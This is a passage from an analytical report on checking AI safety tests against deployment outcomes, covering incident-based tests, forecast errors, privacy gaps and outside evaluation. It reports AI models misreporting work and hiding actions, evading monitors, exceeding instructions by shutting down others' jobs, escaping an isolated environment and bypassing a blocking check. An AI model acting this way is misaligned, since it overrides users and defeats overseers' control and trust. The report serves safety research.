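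These results still cover only one pair of models. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If similar graders produced the reward, the test score and the production measurement, all three would miss the same kinds of flattery. OpenAI did not publish a score for the withdrawn April version, so outsiders can't tell whether the new test would have stopped that launch.

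### What a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview missed

Anthropic expected Claude Mythos Preview to be far more capable than its earlier models and worried that the model might damage the company's systems. Previously, staff could use a new model as soon as it passed the tests Anthropic runs during training. This time, Anthropic kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. These included a large automated audit and attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights. The team also replayed a week of real prompts from staff to coding agents.

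The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The team recommended going ahead, and staff began using the model on 24 February 2026. However, the review also found that the model sometimes reported steps it had not carried out or submitted proofs it knew were wrong. It was also better than its predecessor at completing a covert side task without alerting a monitor.

The most concerning behaviour appeared only in use. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. Typically, the model went too far in trying to complete a legitimate task. In one case, it published internal technical material against a user's wishes. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it also shut down everyone's similar jobs. On rare occasions, the model tried to conceal what it had done.

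Automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000. A 24-hour review could easily miss behaviour that rare.

When Anthropic looked back at the review, it found other reasons besides rarity. The automated auditor has trouble imitating very long sessions, which worried the company most. A small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives a model, and the 24-hour limit led the team to concentrate on blatant failures. The review had already included a week of real prompts, so realistic starting points were evidently not enough.

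Anthropic used the incidents to write new tests. Besides the rerun coding sessions, it added real sessions that had gone wrong to its automated audit. It also wrote simulated tasks designed to elicit destructive shortcuts. The final version of Mythos Preview took such a shortcut 0.3% of the time. In another 0.5% of cases it was ineffective, for example because it gave up without looking for a safe alternative. Anthropic measures both rates because a model that attempted nothing would get a perfect score on the first.

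Results on tests of this kind can improve while the number of incidents rises. On every assessment that isolated the model's own tendencies, all the versions in use at Anthropic appeared less risky than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the greater danger mostly to the model's abilities and the new work people gave it. For example, if a model's failure rate halves but staff give it ten times as much risky work, there will be five times as many incidents.

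### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar surprise. OpenAI had built a model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old problem in geometry. When OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access, the model kept trying where earlier models had stopped.

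In one task, OpenAI told the model to share its results only on the company's chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment to do so. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and worked around a check that had blocked it. Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable, so a safeguard that examines one action at a time can miss what the steps lead to.

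OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote difficult tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it, and it now lets users see more of what the model is doing.

OpenAI checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only minor ones, such as the model exploring other machines without a good reason. OpenAI then restored limited access. On 20 July 2026, it reported seeing no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

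OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. It restricted access at first, then made the model more widely available inside the company. Anthropic similarly plans to repeat its short review for future models, with practice runs and more tests inside the real coding tools.

### Whether the new tests made the model safer

OpenAI also reports that improving on the tests it built from incidents "led to safer behavior once deployed in production". This is plausible, but the company gives no figures. To check the claim, readers would need the test scores before and after the changes, the failure rates in use, and the number of sessions behind those rates.

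Even with those figures, it would be hard to separate the effect of the tests from that of OpenAI's other changes. A monitor that pauses suspicious sessions will prevent some failures even if the model is as inclined to misbehave as before. Users who can see more of a session may also step in sooner.

A few weeks without a serious failure are also weak evidence of improvement. If serious failures had occurred in one session in 1,000 before the pause, staff would need about 3,000 sessions without one to be reasonably confident that the failure rate had fallen.

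The replay tested the safeguards on the same failures that had inspired them. OpenAI also notes that the model does not misbehave in every replay, partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without misbehaviour therefore means little unless the evaluators know how often the old version misbehaves in the same replay.

OpenAI ran a similar retrospective test after an incident that OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) summarises as rogue AI agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards then protecting its public products would have prevented the incident. Such a result can show that safeguards stop a known sequence of actions, but a future incident may involve a different sequence.

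A company could test more directly whether tests based on incidents reduce repeat failures. Suppose it has recorded 40 kinds of minor failure. It picks 20 at random and writes tests for them, and engineers work on the model until it does well on those tests. If these 20 kinds then recur much less often than the other 20, the tests and the work they prompted probably made the difference. If both groups decline equally, the cause may be the monitor, or the repairs may also have helped with the untested failures. It would be wrong to leave serious failures untested for the sake of such an experiment.

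### How choosing failures distorts the scores

Each case in a test built from incidents was chosen because a model got it wrong, so the failure rate on such a test is usually far higher than in ordinary traffic, as with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts.

Testing only on requests the old model failed can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose the old and new support agents each have an independent 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 difficult requests. The old agent tries each request once and fails about 100. The evaluators make a test from those 100 requests, and the new agent fails about 10 of them. It seems to have eliminated 90% of the failures, but the old agent would also fail only about 10 if it tried them again.

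Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme result tend to give a more ordinary one the next time. The evaluators can avoid the mistake by rerunning the old agent on the same cases and comparing the new agent's score with the score from that rerun.

A rerun doesn't help if the two agents have different weaknesses. Suppose the old agent fails half the time when customers argue and never when they plead, and the new agent does the reverse. A test built from the old agent's failures contains only customers who argue, so the old agent fails half the cases and the new one fails none. But if customers argue and plead equally often, the two agents fail equally often in use.

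Anthropic acknowledges this bias in its automated audit, where a new model would look less concerning if it was just as bad but in other situations. It believes the effect was small, because the results hardly depended on which model's sessions it started from. In the test that reran single actions, however, the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used. Mythos Preview was less destructive either way, so the test supports the ranking of the two models much better than the size of the gap.

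OpenAI similarly expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse than Astra on its fixed set of jailbreaks, because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. A fairer comparison would also include failures of the new model. There are no production failures to draw on before the model's release, but a deployment simulation can produce some.

### After the model has trained on its failures

Developers usually want to train a model not to repeat a failure, but a good score on the same cases may then mean only that the model has learned those cases. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview did not reuse prompts or detailed scenarios from training, except in its review of training itself. Anthropic also keeps parts of its audit private so that descriptions of the scenarios don't end up in the training data of later models.

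Six days after publishing its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, and how one of them, a honeypot test, related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. A honeypot gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol took it in more than half of its runs and Astra in none. In the simulated coding work described earlier, by contrast, flags for serious misbehaviour only halved.

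The coding result is probably a better guide to what staff will experience. Astra may have done so well on the honeypot because the scenario resembled the situations OpenAI had worked hardest to fix, or because the model recognised that it was a test. OpenAI also warns in its revision that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

### Guarding against the last failure

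Tests built from incidents can't cover failures nobody has seen. A test for flattery would not have revealed that OpenAI's long-running model would leave its isolated environment. Tests based on earlier models might also have missed this, because those models stopped at the same obstacle.

Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks that existed beforehand would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the failure involved something that nobody had thought to check. The lack of fully preventable incidents is partly a result of how Wu chose them, since a failure that a check had stopped would never have entered the collection.

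The usual reply is that a test built from an incident can be worth keeping even if it doesn't predict new failures, because developers constantly retrain models and edit their instructions, and any of these changes can bring back an old fault. Wu judged that the guards added after the 15 incidents would prevent 13 of them from recurring. Every recurrence involved a fault that Wu had repaired only where it first appeared. No recurrences were recorded once Wu had turned a lesson into an automatic check of the whole system.

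This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from one person's system over eight weeks, and Wu and an AI assistant both built the guards and assessed them. Most of the guards check ordinary software, which is easier to test than a language model. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) explains that conventional software tests cover code paths that engineers can list, while an agent has a range of possible behaviours in an open environment.

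Developers can run a test on every new version to find out whether an old fault has returned, even if all recent models pass it. In 2025, OpenAI planned to stop publishing an older set of safety tests that no longer measured progress because recent models scored close to perfectly on it, but such a set can still be used to catch regressions. OpenAI used regression testing to check that Astra resisted jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

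Passing the test doesn't rule out a low failure rate. Even after 300 test runs with arguing customers and no failures, the support agent could still promise improper refunds to about 1% of such customers.

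## Obstacles inside the company that runs the model

The company that runs a model has better evidence about its tests than anyone else, but can't always use it. Some conversations are private, the company can learn outcomes after the next model is out, and the service changes while the team is measuring it. The people who see failures often work apart from the people who write the tests.

### Conversations the company can't use

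When Williams and colleagues checked OpenAI's forecasts, they left out employees' conversations, the API and Codex, as well as the opted-out users, temporary chats, enterprise accounts and attachments mentioned earlier. They dropped the attachments because their software couldn't yet process them. The results therefore miss several important uses:

- office work in companies that pay for the enterprise version
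- products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, such as a shop's support agent
- customers' coding agents, which can change or delete files
- questions about an uploaded contract, spreadsheet or medical report
- conversations that people choose to keep private, which may be the most sensitive ones

Comparing the forecast with the outcome doesn't reveal this gap, because both leave out the same people. Suppose a company can use only 60% of its traffic. The model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 replies in that traffic and 60 of every 100,000 in the rest, so the rate for the whole service is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36 per 100,000. The team forecasts 20, measures 20 and concludes that its test is accurate, although the true rate is almost twice as high.

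A new privacy rule can also make the model appear to have changed. If the company adds a clearer way to opt out, and people with sensitive questions use it, the measured rate may fall even though the model behaves as before.

OpenAI partly avoided the problem for coding agents by studying its own staff's Codex sessions, which Williams and colleagues used to test their simulated tools. Other companies hold the logs for the products they build. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe a similar split in health care, where the developer tracks the system's stability and any drift in its behaviour, and the hospital checks whether clinicians can use it safely. They warn that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations.

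Instead of asking to see conversations, a developer could give its grading instructions to the company that runs the model. The company would run the grader on its own conversations and report only how many replies it checked and how many the grader flagged. The company's staff would have to check some of the labels by hand, because the developer couldn't see the replies. This is a suggestion, not an established practice.

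Safety monitoring might supply similar counts. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in most settings inside and outside the company. Researchers could use the number of alerts per 100,000 replies to check whether failures are more common in the traffic that a forecast leaves out, without reading any of that traffic. Some customers' contracts may prohibit even this use of alert counts.

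### Outcomes that arrive too late

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's behaviour from day 7 to day 21 after its release. They first looked at the outcomes in late April, the same month OpenAI published its safety report on the next model, GPT-5.5. A company that needed the results sooner could have looked almost four weeks earlier, but development of GPT-5.5 was probably well advanced by then.

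Suppose a company releases a new version of its support agent every six weeks. It has the outcomes after three weeks, then spends one week finding out why the forecast was wrong and two more revising and running the test. The revised test is ready just in time for the next release. If the company releases a version every four weeks, the next one is released after only the old test, and the revised test can help only with the version after that.

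Competition can also shorten the time for testing. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted reports in its coverage of OpenAI's 2025 safety framework that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. But a developer can slow down. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected that an agent in training was sending questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the agent's isolation. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

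Waiting a week before measuring may exclude the unusual conversations of people who are just trying the new model, but it can also miss the worst failures, because a company withdraws a bad model quickly. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in less than a week, so measurements that started on day 7 would have included no conversations with it.

The best remedy is to measure several times. The GPT-5.4 sample averaged about 50,000 conversations a day. The model misstated or invented tool results in 207 of every 100,000 replies, so one day's sample would contain about 100 cases. The random error would be roughly 10%, small enough to reveal a forecast that is off by a factor of two. Unsafe replies about self-harm occurred only 3.7 times per 100,000, so the sample would contain about two cases a day and 26 in two weeks. Even the two-week count has a random error of about 20%.

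The team could grade more conversations each day, but a large sample from one Tuesday would still provide little evidence about weekends. It could therefore start reviewing common behaviours and serious incidents on the first day, and base the final score on the two-week measurement.

A company can gather some evidence before release. OpenAI's staff first use a new model in their daily work, and the company considers how the model behaves there when deciding whether to release it. This saves weeks, though the public's requests differ from those of staff.

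### Changes during the measurement

A forecast can be wrong even though the test was right, for example if an engineer shortens the support agent's instructions after the evaluators have made it. Suppose the evaluators forecast 20 improper refund promises per 100,000 replies, and the engineer makes this change halfway through a two-week measurement. The measured rate is 20 per 100,000 in the first week and 100 per 100,000 in the second.

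The shorter instructions may not explain the whole rise, because the customers may have changed too. The evaluators can separate the two causes by rerunning the agent with both sets of instructions on both weeks' conversations. The rates in this invented example are per 100,000 replies.

| | First week's conversations | Second week's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 20 | 25 |
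| Shortened instructions | 80 | 100 |

The shorter instructions quadrupled the rate, and the change in customers raised it by 25%. The evaluators should rerun their test whenever someone edits the instructions, but they have little reason to rewrite the test itself.

Comparing versions only works if the team recorded which version wrote each reply. A company can make the comparison more reliable by keeping a small random share of users on the original version until the measurement ends. It shouldn't do this if the change repairs a serious fault, so the comparison will often be least reliable for the worst failures.

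OpenAI's data have this problem because the company updated its models' standing instructions during the deployments. Such updates blur the weekly rates and could also distort the analysis of why forecasts failed. If the live instructions changed and the rerun on GPT-5.4's own conversations didn't copy the change, Williams and colleagues would have attributed the effect of the change to the simulated service.

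The researchers forecast 10.6 cases of emotional reliance on the chatbot per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, slightly fewer than for GPT-5.2, but the real rate was 32.1. By their calculation, outdated conversations can't have caused an error of more than a factor of about 2.5 in any category, so they could explain most of this threefold error but not all of it. The evaluators need newer conversations if outdated ones caused most of the error, but they need to repair the simulated service if that was the main cause.

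Safeguards also change. During the weeks when OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards around its long-running model, it was still adjusting them to interrupt users less often. That record therefore covers a series of slightly different systems and may not apply equally to the latest one.

Product teams often can't work out which part of their system failed. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models. Some had plenty of test results but couldn't use them to make improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the model or the system that retrieves documents for it. If the support agent promises an improper refund, the model may have failed to follow the refund policy, or the retrieval system may have supplied last year's version.

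Monitoring tools don't solve this by themselves. Naveed and colleagues found that none of the 94 sources they reviewed covered an entire production system, from the incoming data to the effect on the user. A team can still save each component's inputs and outputs, then rerun a failed conversation with one component changed at a time, for instance by replacing the old policy document with the correct one.

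Sometimes the test really is at fault. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in tests and in production. All six models behaved less safely in the tests than in comparable production situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

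The researchers then changed what they told the model. Telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This is better evidence about the cause than the gap alone because the researchers changed one thing and observed the effect. A developer that saw only the gap might have blamed evaluation awareness in general and concentrated on hiding from the model that it was being tested.

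### Separate teams and separate records

Evaluators and deployment teams usually need different information about the same failure. When the support agent promises an improper refund, a support worker may record "refund dispute, customer compensated" and close the ticket. The evaluators need the full conversation, the version of the agent, the data it saw and the number of replies it wrote that week. If nobody has the job of collecting these details for them, they may never add the failure to their test. This is an inference from how the two jobs differ, since there is little direct evidence about these teams inside the leading AI companies.

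There is better evidence that many companies lack basic evaluation and monitoring. Without monitoring, a company has no deployment outcomes to compare with its test results. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, who held 26 interviews and collected 332 survey responses. Only 36.3% reported proper evaluation mechanisms, and manual testing took up 76.6% of the teams' effort. According to figures cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, fewer than half of organisations actively monitor their production AI for accuracy, drift and misuse, and among small firms the share is 9%.

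A company may collect complaints in a form that nobody can use. Frik and colleagues worked with the online marketplace eBay, where 24 specialists, including product managers, designers, engineers and lawyers, assessed the feedback tools of AI products. The researchers found little guidance on designing feedback forms that are easy for users and useful to product teams. They cite an experiment in which feedback about particular parts of a system worked better than feedback about its output as a whole. For the support agent, a complaint that it quoted the wrong policy would be more useful than a thumbs-down.

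The two teams can start by agreeing on a list of failures and a definition for each. Every incident record would then contain the category, the version, a link to the conversation where privacy rules allow it, and a note on whether any existing test covers the failure. For health products, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also want clinical and development teams to set the passing thresholds together. A support team that had helped set the acceptable number of improper refunds would know which ones to report.

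### Reluctance to show that a test failed

A wrong forecast can embarrass the people who made it. It casts doubt on the release they approved and gives a product team that disliked their last warning a reason to ignore the next one.

Several papers describe related pressures before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to a conflict of interest in companies that compete on speed and also decide when their own systems are too risky. Safety teams can face pressure to test less or approve a model early. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that companies might have an incentive to make their tests too easy, because their models are more likely to fail demanding ones. The same incentives might also make evaluators slow to reveal a failed forecast after release, but this is a further inference.

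A company's own staff can find and publish faults in its tests. Williams and colleagues published results and corrections that counted against their own method, and Hsu and Arnesen showed that their company's safety tests misjudged all six models they studied. *The Watchtower Imperative* calls self-evaluation by developers "structurally incapable of ensuring safety", which may still be true of safety as a whole.

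Outsiders can't see how many comparisons stay unpublished. OpenAI said it didn't check its GPT-5.5 forecasts in the next safety report because its simulation had changed too much. That reason is credible, but if a team can decide after release which forecasts to check, it can also drop the ones that look bad.

A company can remove that choice by announcing before release when and how it will publish the comparison. It can also give the scoring to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) recommended evaluation teams that are separate from the model's developers, with clear responsibilities and incentives to be accurate. Such incentives would reward an evaluator for correctly forecasting a high failure rate, even if the forecast delayed a product.

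OpenAI will also host staff from the research organisation Transluce for six weeks, under an agreement made in November 2026 and described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will review how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking, and will report to both the company and the public.

### How OpenAI reviews a release

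OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the handling of a model into research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to each new stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

Before staff can use a model outside an isolated environment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect its misbehaviour. Some of these tests replay records of Codex sessions. Before public release, the company runs more tests and reviews the alerts raised during staff use to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

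OpenAI also lets any employee propose an incident for publication, even when a team is reluctant to publish it. If people disagree, the advisory group decides. The company says it also looks for incidents of misalignment without waiting for a proposal.

OpenAI's other rules also cover evidence from production. Its May 2026 governance framework lists monitoring after release, experience with other deployed models and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. In September, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, including investigations of misalignment, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

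These reviews decide whether a model may move to the next stage. A review can reach the right decision even if one of its tests is bad, for example because a second test or a cautious reviewer makes up for it. To learn which tests to trust, a company also has to score each test against what happened later.

### A minimum design for a working loop

A small team could start with one behaviour and six elements. For the support agent's improper refund promises, they would look like this:

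1. A dated forecast. Before release, the evaluators file a rate, a plausible range and a description of the conversations it covers, in a place where they can't edit it later. If they improve the method after release, they file a second forecast and keep the first.
2. A fixed grader. The team stores the grading model, its instructions and the software around it until the check is complete. If it has to change the grader, it runs the new one on both the test replies and the production replies. Williams and colleagues had to recalculate GPT-5's results on OpenAI's difficult prompts for this reason. Privacy rules may require the company to delete the replies before then, so the team should agree on a retention period in advance.
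3. A versioned model. Each sampled reply carries the version of the model, instructions, tools and filters that produced it.
4. A measurement window. The team sets the dates before release, with an early reading for serious failures and a later one for the score. It also decides what to do if the service changes halfway through, for example to score each version separately.
5. A named owner. One person has to obtain the data, publish the comparison inside the company and answer for the result before the next release review. This person needs access to the production records and shouldn't be responsible for the launch date.
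6. A rule for revising or retiring the test. The team writes it before anyone has seen the outcomes.

The rule needs two conditions because a large miss can happen by chance when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the team grades 200,000 replies. With a forecast of 20 per 100,000, it would expect about 40 flags, and 120 would clearly show that the forecast was wrong. With a forecast of 1 per 100,000, it would expect about two flags, but it would see five or more about 5% of the time even if the forecast were exactly right. A team tracking 20 such behaviours would see about one false alarm per release.

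The team could therefore investigate any forecast that is wrong by more than a factor of two, if chance would produce a miss that large less than 1% of the time. For serious harms, one confirmed case of a kind that the test was supposed to rule out should be enough to start an investigation. These thresholds are illustrative, and a team whose weekly rates vary a lot might need wider ones.

The repair depends on what the investigation finds. If the forecast was right for the original version, the team keeps the test and reruns it on the new version. If customers have changed, the evaluators replace the old conversations. If the simulated order database behaved unlike the real one, they repair the database. They revise the test's prompts or grading instructions only if those are at fault.

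If repairs to the test have been made and its forecasts are still wrong for, say, three releases in a row, the company should stop using the test to predict that rate. It can keep running the test to see whether an old fault has come back, as long as nobody treats the score as a forecast.

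## How outside evaluators can check tests without private data

An outside evaluator can test the support agent through the company's public interface and forecast 20 improper refund promises per 100,000 replies, but only the company can count how many the agent later makes to real customers.

Most academic groups and non-profits lack private data on the leading AI models. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that outside evaluators often had only the same access as paying customers. Those who could test a model before launch rarely had more than a few weeks, and they almost never saw its chain of thought. The developer decided how much they saw.

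### Old public conversations in place of private ones

OpenAI's researchers tested whether outsiders could run a deployment simulation with public conversations instead of private ones. They used WildChat, a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had collected these by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let the researchers publish their transcripts without identifying details.

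Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They graded the replies and compared the failure rates with those OpenAI had measured in production. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI conversations, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00014). The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

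If a forecast of 20 per 100,000 is off by a factor of 2.44, the true rate is about 8 or about 49. Forecasts with this much error can distinguish a common failure from a rare one, but they can seldom show whether a new model is worse than the last. Of the 27 changes in disallowed content that OpenAI measured between these releases, 22 were smaller than a factor of 2.44. Comparing two WildChat simulations cancels some of the error, but this method is still wrong about which model is worse more than a third of the time, so it is a poor basis for blocking a release.

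*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) added GPT-5 and the older o3 and tracked 19 behaviours. Its forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time, and the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in production, although the people in those conversations had been talking to much older models. An outsider who could see the model's tool calls might therefore have discovered this behaviour without any private data.

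Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the graders, the error rose from 2.5 to 3.1. The rise was not statistically significant, but they compared so few behaviours that the test could easily have missed a real effect. With five models, Sheahan and Carroll found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0. The worst affected behaviour was concealing uncertainty, which is hard to notice without seeing the model's doubts in its reasoning, and the error there roughly tripled.

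OpenAI also had advantages in this experiment that an outsider would lack. It generated the replies with the safety systems used with its deployed models, and it used graders it had already validated. An outsider who sends the same conversations through the API may get a differently configured service and has to build a grader from scratch, so the average error of 2.44 is probably close to the best an outsider could do with this data.

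### Other developers and agents

WildChat may predict OpenAI's failure rates better than other companies' because its conversations came from people using OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues say they don't know whether it does. They ask other developers to run the same comparison on their own traffic, since answering the question requires that data.

Even for ChatGPT, the collection only roughly matches ordinary use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls it probably the best public dataset of its kind but warns that power users dominate it. About two thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A newer version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations toward the end of the dataset, so the newest data may be the least like ordinary use.

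The forecasts were worst for agent-related behaviours, such as misreporting completed work or inventing tool results. Sheahan and Carroll put six behaviours in this group and report errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. This must be a different kind of average from the 3.6 above, because the same six make up most of the eight misaligned behaviours in that figure. A plain average can be very high if the model hardly ever showed one of the behaviours on WildChat. Old chats contain few long tasks with tools, so a model has few chances to fail at such tasks.

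The real rates for these six behaviours came from ChatGPT. Nobody has checked WildChat against production data from coding agents, where the mismatch would probably be even larger.

A public collection can also lose its value as a test once companies know that outsiders use it. A developer could train its model on the WildChat conversations, deliberately or by accident, and the model would then do better on them than in real use.

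### Ranking models from several companies

Because WildChat is public, anyone can give the same conversations to rival models. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. They compared the resulting ranking with scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models in invented high-stakes situations. For the 11 models with both scores, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

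The agreement is surprising because one method uses everyday requests and the other is designed to provoke deception or resistance to oversight. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Everyday replies may reflect a general tendency that also shows when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals, in which case neither ranking is much use for judging rare, serious ones. Both sets of scores also follow a similar trend over time, so the models' release dates could account for some of the agreement.

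A judge made by OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 reversed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. More importantly, nobody compared these rankings with production rates at the other companies.

### Figures that developers publish

Outsiders can score a developer's forecasts without seeing any conversations if the developer publishes each forecast before release and the measured rate afterwards. Readers of the GPT-5.4 study can calculate that the simulation did no better overall than assuming no change, and the public registry shows when the researchers revised their forecasts.

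The weakness is that the developer produces both numbers. It chooses the behaviours, dates and traffic, and runs the grader. Outsiders also have difficulty spotting honest mistakes. Williams and colleagues caught a copying mistake in their rate of fabricated facts, but a reader with only the registered figures would have had no reason to suspect it.

Developers could also publish totals that describe how people use a model. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists examples such as the number of users, the volume of use in each sector, the purpose of requests and how often applications use tools. These totals don't measure failures, but an evaluator could use them to make a public dataset more representative.

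Suppose 5% of the public conversations are about health, and a model fails in 40 of every 100,000 replies about health and 10 of every 100,000 other replies. The simulated rate is 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 10 = 11.5 per 100,000. If the company reveals that health makes up 15% of its real traffic, the evaluator can correct the forecast to 0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 10 = 14.5. The correction works only for subjects the public conversations cover, so it can't make up for missing agent sessions.

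Companies may refuse to share a breakdown by sector or region because it could show competitors where to look for customers. Totals are also easy to misread. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a monitoring figure can be very good for detecting failures but unsuitable for ranking two systems. If one company flags borderline replies and another ignores them, the more careful company will look worse, so readers need each company's definitions along with its numbers.

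### Working inside the company

Outsiders can examine private evidence if a company gives them supervised access. In February 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, began a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from misaligned agents inside those companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI.

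A second example is an investigation that followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

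*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes assessments in which evaluators get access comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, which is a step toward that level of access.

An evaluator with this kind of access could settle most doubts about a published forecast by drawing their own random sample of production replies, rerunning the grader and reading the replies it flagged. No conversation would need to leave the company. Neither of METR's exercises had this purpose, but a developer that already lets evaluators in could add this check with little extra work.

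The main objection is that evaluators depend on the company they are judging, because the company decides whether to invite them and whether to invite them back. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* accepts this tension in order to get useful data, since excluding everyone with ties to the company would often make rigorous evaluation impossible. It recommends contracts that require evaluators to disclose how they collected and analysed the data, and replication by others where possible.

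Confidentiality also limits what the public can check. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies would be unlikely to share such information without these protections, but readers have to trust the evaluator about whatever stays secret.

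### The dismissals at OpenAI

Supervised access also depends on employees who can talk to the evaluators. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covers both sides of the dispute.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but it gave no details of what they had done. It denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work requires a high degree of trust.

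The three researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the only reason he was given for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. They fear that the way OpenAI has talked about the dismissals discourages staff from disagreeing openly, and they urge the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

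Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing an assigned job, and a company can enforce a real rule for a bad reason. Outsiders can't judge the case without knowing what Korbak told METR and which rule OpenAI applied.

The dispute could still make supervised access less useful, because an employee who isn't sure what is allowed will probably tell an evaluator less, even if OpenAI was right about these three. A written list of what staff may share, agreed before the evaluators arrive, would protect both the employee and the company's secrets.

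OpenAI has also lost people who know this subject well. Korbak was a core contributor to the deployment simulation study, Balesni ran closely related experiments, and Wang helped with the WildChat work.

### Reports from the public

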